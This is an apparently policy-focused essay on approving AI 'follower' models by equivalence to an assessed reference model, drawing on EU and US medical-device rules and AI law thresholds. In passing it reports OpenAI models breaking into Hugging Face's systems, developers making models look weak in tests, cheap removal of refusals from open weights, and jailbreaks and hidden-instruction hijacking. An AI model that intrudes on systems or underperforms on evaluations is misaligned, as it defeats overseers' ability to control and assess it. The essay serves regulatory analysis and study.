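| A recent Chinese open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 | The weights, but little about the training data | The developer hasn't signed the code, so the AI Office may have no report |
| An open-weight model from before 10 July 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 | The weights and a paper on the training | Current followers are more capable than it is |
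| A recent open-weight model from a company that has signed | The weights, and perhaps a published assessment | It may not have had a full assessment, and is probably months behind the leaders |

A recent open-weight model from a signatory looks like the most promising reference model. Amazon signed the code in 2025 and released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. If Ergo has been through the full assessment, a rival could download it and study it closely. But Ergo was 175 days behind the closed models, so a follower nearer the frontier would score higher than Ergo and fail the condition on benchmarks. The visibility condition therefore excludes most companies that would want to compare themselves with a leader, though those that match another follower can still meet it.

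A few business partners may be exceptions. Microsoft trains its own models, and an October 2025 agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The contract determines whether Microsoft could use one of OpenAI's models as a reference.

### How a similar condition worked for medical devices

European law has applied a stricter condition to some medical devices since May 2021. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the maker of an implant or another device in the highest risk class normally has to test it in patients. Article 61(5) lets the maker skip this if its device is equivalent to a competitor's in technical, biological and clinical characteristics. The maker must also have a contract that gives it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical file, and the competitor's clinical evaluation must have met the new Regulation's standards. There is therefore no exemption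 for older evidence like the one the AI code gives to older models.

The maker still has to plan studies for after the launch. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must endorse the claim of equivalence.

MDCG's *Guidance on exemptions from the requirement to perform clinical investigations* (2023), written by a group of national regulators, ranks ways of learning about another device by how much access they give. A contract gives full access, testing samples of both devices and reading public documents gives medium access, and reading public documents alone gives low access. The competitor may have changed its design over the years, so a published study may describe a different version from the sample being tested. An AI follower with a customer account has the same problem if the leader has updated its model since publishing its test results.

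The regulators also point out that better access doesn't make two devices more alike. A company that gets the full file on its competitor's device may find a difference that defeats its claim of equivalence. This is a good reason to require access, since a company that knows less about that device will find fewer differences.

According to Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*, the Regulation effectively ended equivalence claims for these high-risk devices, unless the maker was comparing two of its own products or had a contract. Figures on how many claims companies gave up are hard to find. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that applications to run clinical investigations stayed steady. If many companies had replaced equivalence claims with their own investigations, applications should have risen. Companies may instead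 have held products back, or kept selling older devices under transitional rules that run until the end of 2027 or 2028.

The contract rule may have protected patients. The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, lists heart valves, metal hip joints and surgical meshes that notified bodies accepted as equivalent under the earlier law but that later injured patients, some of whom died. The alliance reports far fewer such incidents since the Regulation took effect and thinks the stricter conditions are the most likely reason. But the Regulation also tightened supervision of the notified bodies, and many older devices are still on sale, so it is not known how much of any improvement is due to the contract rule.

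In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop the contract and let makers rely on devices with "similar" clinical and biological characteristics. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says the reform would cut costs and prevent shortages while keeping patients safe. The BioMed Alliance objects that new high-risk implants could go on sale without any study in patients. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts a smaller effect, because makers would still need "sufficient access" to the other device's data.

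In *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, supports the part of the change that would allow similar materials, with proper guidance, but opposes allowing similar medical conditions. A stent may behave differently in a coronary artery than in an artery elsewhere in the body. Team-NB doubts that another device's data would be very informative if all three kinds of equivalence could be based on similarity. The reform was still under discussion in June 2026, and the European Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

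For AI, a contract rule would let leaders decide which competitors could use the shortcut. Dropping the contract without another source of information would let followers claim equivalence to models they know little about. The remaining options are to choose a reference that anyone can inspect, or to have someone other than the follower examine the leader's model.

### An open-weight reference

A regulator could pick an open-weight model, assess it fully and let developers compare their own models with it. The follower could study the weights, remove the refusals and run as many tests as it liked without asking a competitor for permission.

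The main public cost would be the assessment, which would take about 80 team-days for the European code's four risks and be repeated whenever the regulator chose a newer model. Followers would pay for the computers to run it. No information about the closed leaders would leak. The regulator would have to be careful about publishing jailbreaks that worked, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

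This would work best for open-weight followers, since people can strip the safeguards from both models. But the regulator would first have to find the reference acceptable with its refusals removed. If the strongest open models failed that test, the regulator would have to choose a weaker reference, which the most capable followers couldn't use.

### A published panel of scores

Alternatively, an institute could test the leading closed models with their safeguards off and publish the scores, along with the tools, settings and number of attempts. A follower would then hire a laboratory to run the same tests on its own model. The FDA similarly publishes guidance on which studies are needed for generic versions of particular drugs.

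This would be cheap for each follower, but the institute would have to keep writing new tasks as developers trained on the old ones. The panel should include an open-weight model that every laboratory must test first. If a laboratory can't reproduce that model's published score, nobody should trust its result for the follower.

Criminals could use published scores to find the model that is best at attacks, and competitors could use them to find a leader's weaknesses. Developers and governments already publish many such scores, so the added harm may be small. Publishing the questions would be worse, because a follower that had to score below 70% in biology could train its model to fail those questions while keeping the dangerous knowledge. The institute should therefore give the questions only to approved laboratories.

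A legal duty to publish may also achieve little by itself. European medical device law has required reports on clinical investigations since 2021, and national regulators receive more than 1,300 applications each year for such studies, but the BioMed Alliance found only four reports on the Commission's interim platform.

### A government institute that tests both models

The British and American tests of Kimi K3 came closest to this third option. UK AISI and CAISI could switch off the American models' safeguards, which no competitor could have done through an ordinary account. They published the comparison on 23 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3's release, and Moonshot didn't need any confidential information from its American rivals.

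That speed made the evaluation less thorough. The institutes tested only cyber skills, and Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from one set of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models. An institute that approved followers would need proper access to both models and have to cover every risk.

The institute could test the reference model once, keep the results, and tell each follower only whether it had passed on each risk. Suppose a full assessment takes 80 team-days and a comparison takes 30 (the second figure is invented). Assessing one reference and ten followers would take 380 team-days, compared with 880 if all eleven had full assessments. Much of that saving would disappear if the institute had to retest the reference every time it changed its tasks.

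The Institute for Security and Technology warns that evaluators still lack agreed methods for measuring several of the most serious risks. It also thinks that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. A steady stream of followers would weaken the premise that there are only a few developers to assess.

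Even a simple pass or fail result reveals something about the reference model's score, because a follower could submit deliberately weakened versions of its own model to find the pass mark. If each result halved the range of possible scores, seven applications would narrow a range of 100 points to less than one. Noise in the tests would make this harder, and the institute could limit repeat applications. A leaked score would do little damage, but someone who stole a copy of a leading model without its safeguards, or records of successful attacks on it, could do a great deal.

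The institute could reduce that danger by running its tests on the leader's computers, so that it never holds the weights. But the leader might then watch the tests and train its next model on them. The European code forbids companies from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts and answers without permission, but an outsider would find it hard to check whether companies obey.

Another weakness is that testing depends on the leaders' cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed voluntarily to let the American institute test their models. A leader that expects its test results to help a cheaper competitor has a reason to offer less access next time. The law could require access, or followers could help pay for the tests, as in the pesticide scheme.

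The institute would also have to give a failed applicant enough detail to contest the decision. It could name the risk and the kind of task, and let a second team with security clearance repeat the test.

To compare how well the leader and the follower watch their customers for misuse, the institute would need more than prompts. It could open accounts with both companies under false names, misuse both services in the same way, and time how long each company took to notice.

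## What happens when the reference model is unsafe or out of date

Even an institute with full access to both models can only show that a follower is about as safe as its reference. If the reference has a fault that nobody has found, a follower with the same fault will pass. American regulators have cleared medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones since 1976, and their experience shows how such faults get passed on.

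### Clearing a device by comparison

Before 1976, most medical devices went on sale in the United States without FDA review. A law passed that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices would have to prove that they were safe and effective. For most of the others, the maker had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and show that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This procedure is called 510(k), after the section of the law, and the older device is called the predicate.

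The two devices must have the same intended use. If they work differently, the maker must show that the new one is as safe and effective as the other and raises no different questions about safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data but doesn't have to.

The first predicates were devices sold before the law passed. Expert panels had sorted these into classes by type, but nobody had checked whether each one was safe, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). In 1990 Congress also let companies use devices cleared by comparison as predicates. A company could then compare device D with C, which the FDA had cleared by comparison with B, and so on back to a device from before 1976 that no regulator had tested.

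### The metal hips

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turns inside a metal cup, without requiring a clinical study. The hip was in the highest risk class, but the 1976 law had temporarily let some devices in that class use the comparison route, and the FDA had not yet ended this arrangement.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain began with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), all three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their patients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

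The ASR XL also differed from all its predicates. Its surface, metal joint and ball size each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three, and its ball was somewhat larger. After manufacturers analysed more than 2,000 failed metal hips, the FDA listed a larger ball among the features that may be associated with heavier wear. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that the failed parts had worn more than predicted by the laboratory tests submitted for clearance.

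De Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) studied 4,406 operations in Australia that used the ASR XL. Within five years, 9.3% of the hips needed repeat surgery, compared with 3.4% of other conventional hips. In the registry for England and Wales, the five-year figure was about 13%, more than four times the registry's average. The ASR XL also did significantly worse than other metal-on-metal hips, so the choice of metal doesn't fully explain the failures. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide in 2010, surgeons had implanted more than 93,000.

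Australian surgeons had been using the ASR XL since 2004, and their registry reported its high failure rate in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the higher failure rate was visible in the registry after nine months. Since May 2016 the FDA has required full approval for all metal-on-metal total hips, and none with that approval is on the American market.

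### A recommendation to replace the pathway

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, whether the 510(k) process protected patients and encouraged innovation. In 2011, the institute's committee replied that the process could not become a test of safety as long as its standard was similarity to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA to stop investing in the process and gather the information needed to design a replacement for Congress to enact. The new system would check safety and effectiveness before and after a device went on sale.

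The committee did not think that unsafe devices were causing a public health crisis. It had some confidence in many of the old devices because doctors had used them for decades. But it found that records of how devices performed after sale were too poor to show how much harm the devices did.

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, answered that the process "should not be eliminated", as reported in California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. He said many of the findings matched changes the agency was already making. The FDA also pointed out that a new system might need an act of Congress, according to BioSpace's *FDA to Seek Public Comment on IOM Recommendations*. The pathway survived, which may be a warning for AI, because a regulator will find it hard to go back to direct tests once an industry has built its products around comparisons.

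### Predicates that makers had recalled

A company can use a recalled device as a predicate if the device's own maker withdrew it voluntarily and neither the FDA nor a court ordered it off the market. The rule for generic drugs is stricter, since the FDA cannot approve a copy of a drug that its maker withdrew for safety reasons. Hardian Health's *Is the US 510(k) process robust enough for AI?* explains that devices already cleared by comparison with a faulty predicate can stay on sale, because the FDA treats each device separately after clearance.

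*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices cleared through 510(k) that were later subject to the FDA's most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices cleared through such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to face a serious recall later as matched devices cleared through others, though the uncertainty range is wide (3.6 to 11.4 times). Some of the difference may also arise because certain types of device are riskier regardless of predicate.

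*The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* found that 32 of the 51 hip devices the FDA approved in the year to May 2020 descended, directly or indirectly, from a predicate recalled for a design fault. Those 32 did not necessarily have the same fault. One device in the study had 242 descendants, so a single bad design can appear in the ancestry of many sound ones.

Most medical devices that use AI have also come through this route. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts 1,195 of 1,247 (96%), compared with roughly 79% of all devices the FDA authorised in a typical recent quarter. One of them, WRDensity, uses AI to judge breast density from scans. Its chain of predicates goes back to at least 1991 and includes products without AI.

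Kim argues that similar design is nearly meaningless as evidence about AI. In one experiment, researchers retrained a language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Kim also cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, 70 of which did worse on external data. This shows how readily a regulator can come to accept comparisons between products that work quite differently, though it doesn't show that the 1,195 devices are unsafe.

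### Losing one point at a time

Suppose a fully assessed AI model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the rule lets a new model be up to one percentage point worse than its reference. If each new model uses the previous one as its reference, the fifth new model could comply with 7% of harmful requests even though every model passed its test.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original | Against a fixed limit of 4% |
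|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | – | – | Passes |
| 1st follower | 3% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2nd follower | 4% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 3rd follower | 5% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 4th follower | 6% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 5th follower | 7% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The table treats the true rates as known. A strict statistical test would slow the decline, because developers would have to show that each follower was less than a point worse even after allowing for error. With the 2,400 prompts per model calculated earlier, a follower that was half a point worse than a reference with a 2% rate would pass only about a third of the time. But a developer that ran 100 times as many prompts would usually pass with a model that was 0.9 points worse, which uses up nearly all of the margin.

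**Always comparing with the original** stops this decline. Makers of generic drugs normally do this, comparing their pills with the brand-name drug rather than the last generic. But this approach doesn't help if the original was bad. If DePuy had compared the ASR XL directly with the McKee-Farrar hip, it would have been matching a product that surgeons had abandoned. AI models also improve so fast that most strong followers would soon be more capable than the original and would fail the comparison for that reason.

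**A fixed limit** applies whatever the reference is like. In 2000 NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments, suggested that no more than 10% of artificial hips should need repeat surgery within ten years. The ASR XL passed 10% in five years, on English and Welsh figures. *Setting benchmark revision rates for total hip replacement* (Kandala, Connock and colleagues, 2015) found that five common types of hip all stayed below 5% among 239,000 patients. NICE halved its limit to 5%. An AI regulator could likewise tighten its limits as safeguards improve.

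The FDA has tried something similar for a few simple devices. Under its *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* (2019), a maker can show that its product meets the agency's published performance criteria instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. The FDA lists ten types of device, including surgical stitches, urinary catheters and soft contact lenses. The maker still has to name a predicate, and although the criteria are fixed for each applicant, the FDA bases them on how devices already on the market perform.

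Limits like these depend on outcomes that can be counted, such as repeat operations or successful jailbreaks. For AI, a fixed limit would therefore work best for safeguards. A regulator would still have to judge what level of dangerous capability was acceptable.

**Letting references expire** would keep very old products from supporting new ones. In 2018 FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Shuren said that about one in five 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA plans ‘generational’ overhaul of medical device approvals*. They considered publishing a list of the devices involved. They also considered retiring old predicates altogether, which might have required action by Congress, according to Muoio's *FDA looks to restrict older predicate devices, introduce new regulatory pathway*.

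The evidence for expiry is weaker than one might expect. A second study from 2023, led by the Harvard economist Alexander Everhart, covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA’s 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. MedTech Dive reports that new devices citing older predicates were less likely to face a recall, while those citing a predicate with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely to face one than average. This may be because a device that has lasted 15 years without trouble is a good one. That reasoning applies less to AI, where a reference model may have been in use for only a few months and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

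Letting a reference expire also doesn't prevent gradual decline if another follower replaces it. A regulator could avoid this by accepting only fully assessed models as references, applying a fixed limit to every follower's safeguards, and retiring each reference after perhaps a year. It would have to pay for a new full assessment every year, but it could share the cost among the followers that relied on that assessment.

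### How the European code handles a bad reference

The European code accepts unassessed models from before July 2025 as possible references, which is the same compromise that Congress made in 1976. This is less risky than it was for hip implants, because the code doesn't allow a follower's benchmark scores to be higher than its reference's. As models improve, fewer new ones can use a reference from 2025, and those that can are relatively weak.

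The code is also stricter than 510(k) about known faults, because they can disqualify a reference model even if nobody has ordered it off the market. Under 510(k), DePuy's chain of predicate devices could begin with three hip implants that surgeons had stopped using.

The code is less clear about whether it allows chains. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A follower that skipped part of that assessment because it was similar to another model presumably hasn't completed it and so can't serve as a reference. Samwald and colleagues support this reading by requiring a company that loses its reference to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. But a company could argue that it completed everything the code required of it at the time. Adding a sentence to the code that rules out chains would prevent the American problem.

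When a reference model loses its status, the company that relied on it has six months to respond. That is better than the American rule for medical devices, under which a device keeps its clearance after its predicate fails. But Z.ai released a successor to GLM-5.2 after about two months, so a developer could replace its model before the six months are up. The appendix also doesn't specify who must tell companies that a reference has failed. Each company decides for itself whether its reference is still valid, and it has a reason not to check carefully. The AI Office could instead keep a public list of suspended references and set a shorter deadline for serious faults.

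### Faults that come to light in leading models

Models from the leading laboratories would be natural references, but people may discover serious faults in them only after release. Fable 5 was already available when another company found a jailbreak that led the American government to suspend access to the model. Hugging Face had to defend its systems against a break-in by OpenAI's models.

If a follower had qualified by comparison with Fable 5 before the jailbreak became known, it would have matched safeguards that were weaker than they looked. Its own tests might have missed the weakness, because its developer would have designed them around known faults.

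A follower that another company trained separately may not share these models' fault, so it would be sensible to test each follower for it. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, evaluators could give each follower a task on a sealed network containing a system it had no permission to enter, and check whether it stayed out. Followers that stayed out could keep their approval, and the others would need a full assessment of the risk of losing control of them.

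A regulator would also have to avoid favoring developers that don't look for problems. A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds may look like a worse source of reference models than one that never searches. Before accepting any model as a reference, the regulator should ask how the developer monitors it and how far back the developer has checked its records.

### Which version a follower should match

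Between November 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's Opus line went from version 4.5 to 5.5, with at least three versions in between. A new version could easily come out before a follower had finished its comparison with the previous one. Safeguards can also change while a model's name stays the same. Fable 5 returned from its suspension in the summer of 2026 with tighter limits, so a follower that matched it in early June would have matched weaker protections than one that matched it afterwards.

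If the follower has to be as safe as the version of the reference model that evaluators assessed, there is evidence to compare it against, but the developer may since have fixed a serious weakness in that version. If the follower has to be as safe as the version currently on sale, the standard changes with each update, and perhaps nobody has assessed the latest one.

A regulator could set separate targets for capability and safeguards. The follower's capability would have to stay at or below that of the assessed version, because the finding of acceptable risk applies to that level of ability. Its safeguards would have to match those of the version on sale when the follower applied, provided that version was at least as well protected as the assessed one. The regulator would fix both targets on the application date, so that an update by the leader during the review couldn't undo months of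 work.

Later fixes would need a separate rule. When the FDA approves a new warning for a brand-name drug, makers of generics have to add it to their labels. Similarly, if a leader found and fixed a new jailbreak, the regulator could privately share the jailbreak with every company whose model relied on that reference. Each company would have a few weeks to show that the jailbreak didn't work on its model, or to stop it from working.

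The regulator would also need access to the assessed version after the leader stopped selling it. Otherwise, if researchers later developed a better test, evaluators could run it on the followers but would have no reference score for comparison.

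## Whether the rule could reach cheap, open-weight and foreign models

A regulator can hold a follower to a reference model's level of safety only if the law covers the follower. Most laws on advanced AI apply to models that took an enormous amount of computing to train, or to companies with large revenues, and a successful follower may meet neither condition. If the follower also publishes its weights or operates from another country, the regulator may struggle to enforce its decisions.

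### One follower under five rules

Suppose a company called Merrow trains a model called Wren, mostly on the answers of a leading American model. Training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, and Wren scores just below the best models on most tests. Merrow's annual revenue is $100 million. The company and its figures are invented, but the five rules in the table are real laws, orders or proposals.

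| Rule | What brings a model under it | Does it cover Wren? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (extra duties for systemic risk) | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Only if the Commission decides that Wren is capable enough |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | No |
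| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | A developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns $500 million a year from AI or spends $1 billion a year on AI research | No |
| American executive order of June 2026 | A high score on a classified test of hacking ability | Possibly, but taking part is voluntary |

Europe comes closest to covering Wren with a binding rule, but Merrow could argue that Wren doesn't quite match the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the capability level at which the rule applies will also rise as the best models improve, which favours a company that is always a few months behind.

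The Commission can instead designate Wren as equivalent to the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This route would matter most for followers. But in February 2026, citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given the criteria for designation a lower priority.

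California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) deliberately leaves out developers behind the frontier. Its findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also say that such companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says an earlier draft would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if developers well behind the frontier became dangerous. The final bill omits that provision. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also high for leading developers. As of May 2026, Epoch AI was tracking only three models above it, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

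Anthropic's proposal would not cover Wren, because Wren would fall below both the computing and the financial thresholds. Anthropic accepts that governments may need a threshold based on capability as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

The American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), already selects models by capability. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models", regardless of computing or revenue. However, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and developers can choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, so Merrow could decline to take part.

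An equivalence rule would therefore do nothing for Merrow in California or New York, because it would shorten a required review and neither state requires one from Merrow. Governments would first have to extend the law to cover followers.

### Why computing thresholds miss distilled models

New York briefly had a rule aimed at distillation. The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models distilled from them using more than $5 million in computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with California's definitions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the distillation clause is gone. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

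CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that naming one technique would miss other ways of making a small model powerful. That objection is fair, but the old clause probably would not have covered Wren even though Wren is a distilled model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent (both rough assumptions), training Wren takes about 2.1 million chip-hours and costs $4.2 million, just under the $5 million limit. The teacher's training would also have had to exceed 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's did not. The original law also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing in total. A Michigan bill uses the same figures, $5 million for one model and $100 million over the previous year, and would probably miss Wren too.

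The European guidelines count some of the computation behind a distilled model. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, it must count the operations used to generate the data, including those used for answers it discarded. It doesn't have to count the operations used to train the teacher model.

Generating answers adds very little. Take the 16 million exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's accusation, and suppose that each ran to 10,000 tokens and the teacher used 200 billion parameters for every token. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is

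2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.4 × 10²² operations,

which is less than 1% of the European threshold. If Merrow collected ten times as many answers, Wren's total would still be only about 3.6 × 10²⁴. Merrow would also have to guess the size of the teacher, since leading companies rarely disclose it. And if somebody had published the answers as a dataset, Merrow could leave them out altogether.

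Counting the teacher's training would close this gap, but it would also cover much less capable models. A teacher that took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train would put Wren at about seven times the threshold, along with a small distilled model that runs on a phone and can barely write code.

The Commission has acknowledged this weakness. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown how developers could reach the frontier with less computing power, and that the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with measures of capability. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the following months. The threshold may soon cover many models that are far from the frontier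 and still miss a few that are close to it.

One big advantage of a threshold based on computing is that developers know before training whether they will cross it. SB 53 requires the state officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether developers can know this in advance and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A model's capability becomes clear only after training, and developers can make their models look weak in tests.

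A law could use both measures. A computing threshold would give large developers early notice, and a short set of tests with fixed pass marks would cover other developers. A follower that advertises scores close to a leader's would struggle to argue that its model was too weak to be covered.

### Recalling a model that people have already downloaded

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had caused a series of incidents, Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a closed model would work much like recalling a drug. The developer would switch the service off, and customers would lose access that day.

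For an open-weight model, the Commission could make the developer take down the files, press European websites to remove their copies, and forbid European companies to offer the model as a service. Hospitals and banks would comply, but someone using the model to break into computers would keep their copy, so a recall would remove most of the model's benefits and leave much of its danger.

Developers cannot recall published weights, which matters even if tests find nothing wrong. In an invented example, two equally capable models each have a 10% chance of a serious fault that the tests missed, and criminals exploiting the fault would do $50 million of damage a month. If the developer of the closed model fixes it after two months, the expected damage is 0.1 × 2 × $50 million, or $10 million. If criminals keep using downloaded copies of the open-weight model for two years, the expected damage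 is $120 million. Defenders might shorten the two years by protecting their own systems. Even so, the same test results can justify releasing a closed model but be too weak to justify publishing weights.

Drug regulation also depends on the patient bearing most of the risk. A doctor can explain the side effects, and the patient can decide that pain relief is worth a chance of nausea. But the victim of a cyberattack has usually never heard of the model that helped the attacker, so labels and warnings can't protect them. Drug regulators face this problem with opioids, which people pass on or sell, and it is one reason generic opioids need the extra tests described earlier.

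### What an open model would have to match

As explained earlier, evaluators would have to compare an open-weight follower without its refusals to a reference model with its safeguards on. This is a demanding standard for the follower. Take a hypothetical closed model that can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks and whose safeguards let 5% of attackers' attempts through, so that attackers succeed about 3% of the time. An open-weight follower with its refusals removed would be as safe by this measure only if it could complete no more than 3% of the same tasks.

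Under this comparison, a fault in the leader's safeguards would lower the standard for followers. If a new jailbreak let half of attempts through, attackers would succeed with the closed model 30% of the time, and a much more dangerous open model could now pass. The regulator should compare followers with the protection the leader was supposed to provide, or suspend comparisons until the leader has fixed the fault.

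Another approach is to treat the service and the weights as separate releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began selling access and four days after the British and American institutes published their tests, so the results were available before the weights were released, which can't be undone. A law could require such an interval and let evaluators use it to test what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Customers could still use the service in the meantime.

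Developers might also build safeguards that last. Researchers have tried several methods:

- **Making refusals harder to remove.** During training, they repeatedly simulate somebody retraining the model for harm, and adjust the weights so that the attempt fails. This has worked against the attacks that researchers had in mind, but others have often got through by changing the method or its settings.
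- **Leaving out dangerous knowledge.** In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and AISI filtered dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. They could still use such information when somebody put it in a prompt.
- **Keeping dangerous skills in separate parts of the model.** The developer can then delete those parts before it publishes the weights. This is the idea behind the research by Anthropic and AE Studio that Amodei mentioned.

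Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. That may be why Moonshot's filtering weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills only slightly.

Evaluators could test a safeguard's durability by giving a skilled team a fixed budget, say $50,000 and two weeks, to restore the dangerous ability. If the team failed, that would be useful evidence that the safeguard could withstand attackers with similar means. It would be much weaker evidence that the safeguard could withstand a government, or methods invented the following year.

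The law also does little to restrain people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the European guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. But in 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because it would burden thousands of harmless adaptations and people with bad intentions would ignore it. Only the original developer can take precautions before the weights are public.

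### Foreign developers in the European market

Suppose Merrow is based outside Europe and the United States. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market in the course of business, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. The Commission's guidelines count offering a model for direct download as placing it on the market. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in Europe before doing so.

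If a company wants European customers, the Commission can demand information and access to its model, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

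Some Chinese developers have a lot of business to lose in Europe. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product design management software. Alibaba could hardly keep that business while ignoring the AI Office. The article also says that about 190 organisations had signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, but that none of them was a Chinese developer of large models.

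The threat is much weaker against a company that only publishes weights. If Merrow has no European office, staff or bank account, the European Commission can fine it €15 million but may never collect the money. European businesses might stop using Wren, but that would hurt Merrow only if it earned money from them. Even with companies that cooperate, the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, and a follower may have released its next model before those discussions end.

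### American proposals on Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 started an argument in Washington over how to treat Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Axios that excellent open models "should be used". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, opposes both a rushed ban and leaving the models alone. It recommends testing them, publishing the results, and then writing standards that any model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to meet.

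One worry in the essay is that these models could harm the people who use them. In one test, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Chinese models have also been easier to hijack through hidden instructions. Another worry is that criminals will use the models against other people.

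**Purchasing rules** are well suited to protecting users. A government can refuse to buy any product containing Wren until someone shows that Wren is as safe as an approved reference, and it needs no authority over Merrow to do so. Such rules can spread. Just Security cites an American guideline on protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies and large customers might adopt a standard for AI models in the same way. The essay estimates that regular government testing would cost $60 million a year.

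But purchasing rules would barely affect misuse, because criminals do not bid for government contracts. Slow publication of test results could also undermine the rules. The author recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months.

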